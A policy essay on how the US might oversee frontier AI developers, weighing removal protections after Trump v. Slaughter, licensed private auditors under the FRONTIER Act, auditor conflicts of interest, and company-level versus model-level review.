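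In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses it acts on the president's behalf and the president must be able to remove them at will. It overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision to the contrary.

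The ruling concerned only the FTC, but its reasoning would cover most agencies that regulate companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treats writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name as uses of executive power. An AI agency that could block a release would almost certainly be using executive power too. Congress could create such an agency and give its leaders ten-year terms, but a president who disliked a decision could dismiss them immediately.

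The Federal Reserve is an exception, and its governors kept their protection in a separate case that day, *Trump v. Cook*. The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the national banks of the early republic. A new AI agency could not claim a similar tradition.

The Court did not rule on bodies that use no executive power, so Congress might be able to bar the president from dismissing the staff of a body that only tests models and reports what it finds. The president could still dismiss the official who decides whether a model can be released. Congress could instead put the testers in the legislative branch, where the Government Accountability Office (GAO) already investigates federal programs. They could publish an alarming result but could not stop a launch, because the Constitution does not let Congress's own officers enforce the law.

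The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. Either rule would make it harder for a president to push a decision through. But a president could also dismiss enough members to prevent the commission from acting. That would block every launch if developers needed the commission's approval, or let every model through if developers could launch unless the commission objected.

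### How private verifiers would work

Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are private auditors, licensed by the government, that check a developer's safety claims and practices. One attraction of IVOs is that a president cannot dismiss their staff. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed them in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, and again in the FRONTIER Act in July. In both versions, the developer hires and pays the auditor.

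| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI's director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Which developers must hire one | Those with over $500 million in revenue | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Regular reports | Twice a year | At least every six months |
| If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It must refer the matter to the Attorney General, with no stated number of hours | It must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |

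The draft's figures come from DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft's audit rules would expire after three years.

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out the procedure in more detail. An organization that wants a license submits a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with new technology. To grant the license, the Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Once hired, the IVO can ask for any records, staff or systems it reasonably needs, without redactions. It examines the company's safety framework, its management, and how it monitors and responds to risks, including those from models the company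 uses only internally.

The IVO sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the text before officials see it. If the report recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the developer's response is enough. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

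An IVO must report within 72 hours of determining that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce can then consider an emergency order. The deadline doesn't limit how long the IVO takes to reach that determination, so an IVO could spend three weeks on it and still report on time.

The regular schedule is also slow for this industry. An IVO that reported on June 1, 2026, could have waited until December 1 for its next report, and Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 between those dates. The bill partly compensates by requiring a supplemental report within seven days if an IVO concludes that a new ability or other information has invalidated an earlier finding. But it does not require an assessment before each launch.

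The system would also take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first IVO with room for a client received its license. Even if an IVO received that license on the day the rules were due, the requirement would take effect about 18 months after the bill became law.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising frontier AI proposal in Congress because it licenses auditors instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, likewise expects competition to improve verifiers' methods. That could happen, but only if customers want strict verifiers, and here the customers are the companies being examined.

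### Auditors who depend on their clients

Sexton warns that IVOs could become "rubber stamps for industry" because developers pay them. In accounting, for example, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for other work in 2000. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and both companies collapsed soon afterward.

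The temptation could be worse in AI because IVOs would have so few clients. Suppose that six developers are large enough to need an IVO and that three IVOs share them equally. An IVO that offended one developer would risk half its income. The government would also hesitate to revoke an IVO's license if that left two developers with nobody to audit them.

The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against this. An IVO would lose its license if it stopped being independent, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, it could keep the license only by showing that it had identified the problem and made an adequate recommendation that the developer failed to carry out. The GAO would report every year on whether IVOs remained independent of the industry. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this as a sign that the drafters remembered the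 lessons of finance.

The bill also requires a yearly audit of whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. For that audit, it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids any payment that depends on the result. The section on IVOs has no such ban, although IVOs have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. It leaves conflicts of interest to rules that the Under Secretary would write later. Congress could extend the audit's ban to IVOs.

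The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so victims of a disaster could rarely hold one responsible. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the threat of lawsuits helps keep accountants careful. The threat of losing a license is a weak substitute because catastrophes are rare, and a lax IVO could go for years without anyone finding out.

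A better remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported a two-year experiment that compared two ways of auditing factories for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired and paid their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

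The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than an opinion about a safety framework. Still, a similar system would be simple to set up for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the Under Secretary would randomly assign each one a licensed IVO with no conflict of interest. Random assignment would also keep officials from sending a hostile auditor to a company they disliked.

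Developers also worry about their trade secrets. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice says the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put them at risk. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose narrow, reasonable security rules on an IVO, such as confidentiality. Random assignment would make these rules more important, because an auditor might examine one developer this year and its main rival the next.

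### The case for overseeing the company

An IVO mostly examines a company and how it works, rather than individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They propose using a spending threshold to determine which companies the law covers, and applying its rules to those companies' activities as a whole. American law already treats banks and insurers this way because their products are risky and change quickly.

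They first argue that it is hard to decide which models a law covers. California's SB 1047 would have used training compute. Around the time the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved by spending more time reasoning before it answered. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The same model can also become more capable with more computing power per answer, which training compute does not include.

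Even the amount of training compute is hard to define. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute used to write that text counts. They would also need rules for failed training runs and for models that keep learning after release. If a covered model invents a more efficient design, they would have to decide whether a small model built on that design is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions have answers, but argue that the answers would be intricate, would differ between states and would soon be out of date.

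They also argue that many dangers do not come from any particular model. A spy could steal a company's research methods, or an employee could sabotage the systems that keep its models under control. A powerful product may combine several models with other software, so testing each model separately would miss what they can do together. A regulator that watches the whole company can look for all of these dangers and learn about new ones before anyone knows which model properties to test for. It would have to watch only the five to ten American companies that build frontier systems.

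Ball and Ramakrishnan want to give rules about models less weight, not abolish them. Some of their objections are weaker against a review based on measured ability, like the one in Executive Order 14409, because a hacking test would have caught o1-mini if it was dangerous, regardless of its training compute. But that kind of review still examines a single model, late in its development.

### Political and technical decisions

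Ball's June 2026 plan in *What Should Be Done* starts from developers' own safety frameworks and separates political decisions from technical ones. How much risk the public should accept in return for a model's benefits is a political question, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for the answer. Politicians are poorly equipped to answer the technical question of whether a classifier stops enough attacks to stay within that limit, and they may be tempted to answer it for the wrong reasons.

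Officials had no such division in the June shutdown. They had no published limit on acceptable risk, so they could not ask experts whether Amazon's jailbreak exceeded it. They decided how much risk was acceptable and whether the jailbreak exceeded it together, within hours.

In practice, the two kinds of decision are hard to keep apart. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would speed up medical research but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people. Experts might estimate the benefit and the risk, but whether the trade is worth making is a value judgment. The bill would leave that judgment to a private auditor paid by the developer. To keep to Ball's division, Congress or an accountable official would have to set the limit, such as a maximum probability of a disaster of a given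 size, and auditors would check models against it.

### Who decides about a particular model

Sexton's main objection to the two House bills is that neither requires the government or an IVO to decide, before a model launches, whether to block it. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides whether to release a model, but no outsider would have to agree with the decision. An IVO could approve a sound procedure and learn only months after a launch that the company had applied it badly.

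An auditor might well have approved of how Anthropic prepared to launch Fable 5, for example, but someone would still have had to judge whether the jailbreak Amazon's researchers found was serious enough to take the model off sale.

A defender of company-level oversight could reply that developers release new versions every few months and change them between releases, so a regulator that had to approve each one would either fall behind or stop looking closely. Sexton acknowledges that government agencies can take years to act. The most dangerous period may also come before launch, when the company is already using the model itself.

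The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would review both models and companies, by assigning hazard levels to models and having examiners watch the company. It would base the levels on the Energy Department's nuclear categories, which depend on how far the harm from an accident could spread. Category 1 covers facilities that could cause serious harm beyond the site, and category 3 covers those where the harm would stay local. With a comparable scale for AI, a developer could work out early what a model would need, and an examiner could check a specific list instead of forming a general impression.

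Examiners who work inside a company can come to see things as its managers do, and even those who spot a problem may not get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its Federal Reserve supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank correct its problems quickly. Rotating examiners regularly would help keep them from adopting the managers' view. Their findings would also need deadlines, after which any unresolved finding would go to someone with the power to act.

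The same idea could close the gap that Sexton identifies without a full review of every model. Before each launch, an examiner or a randomly assigned IVO would sign a short statement on whether the new model fell within the hazard level and safeguards that the reviewer had already assessed. If it did, the developer could go ahead. Otherwise, a named official would have a fixed number of days to allow the launch, attach conditions or block it, and would have to give reasons. Most new versions would pass without delay, and it would be clear who had decided on the rest.
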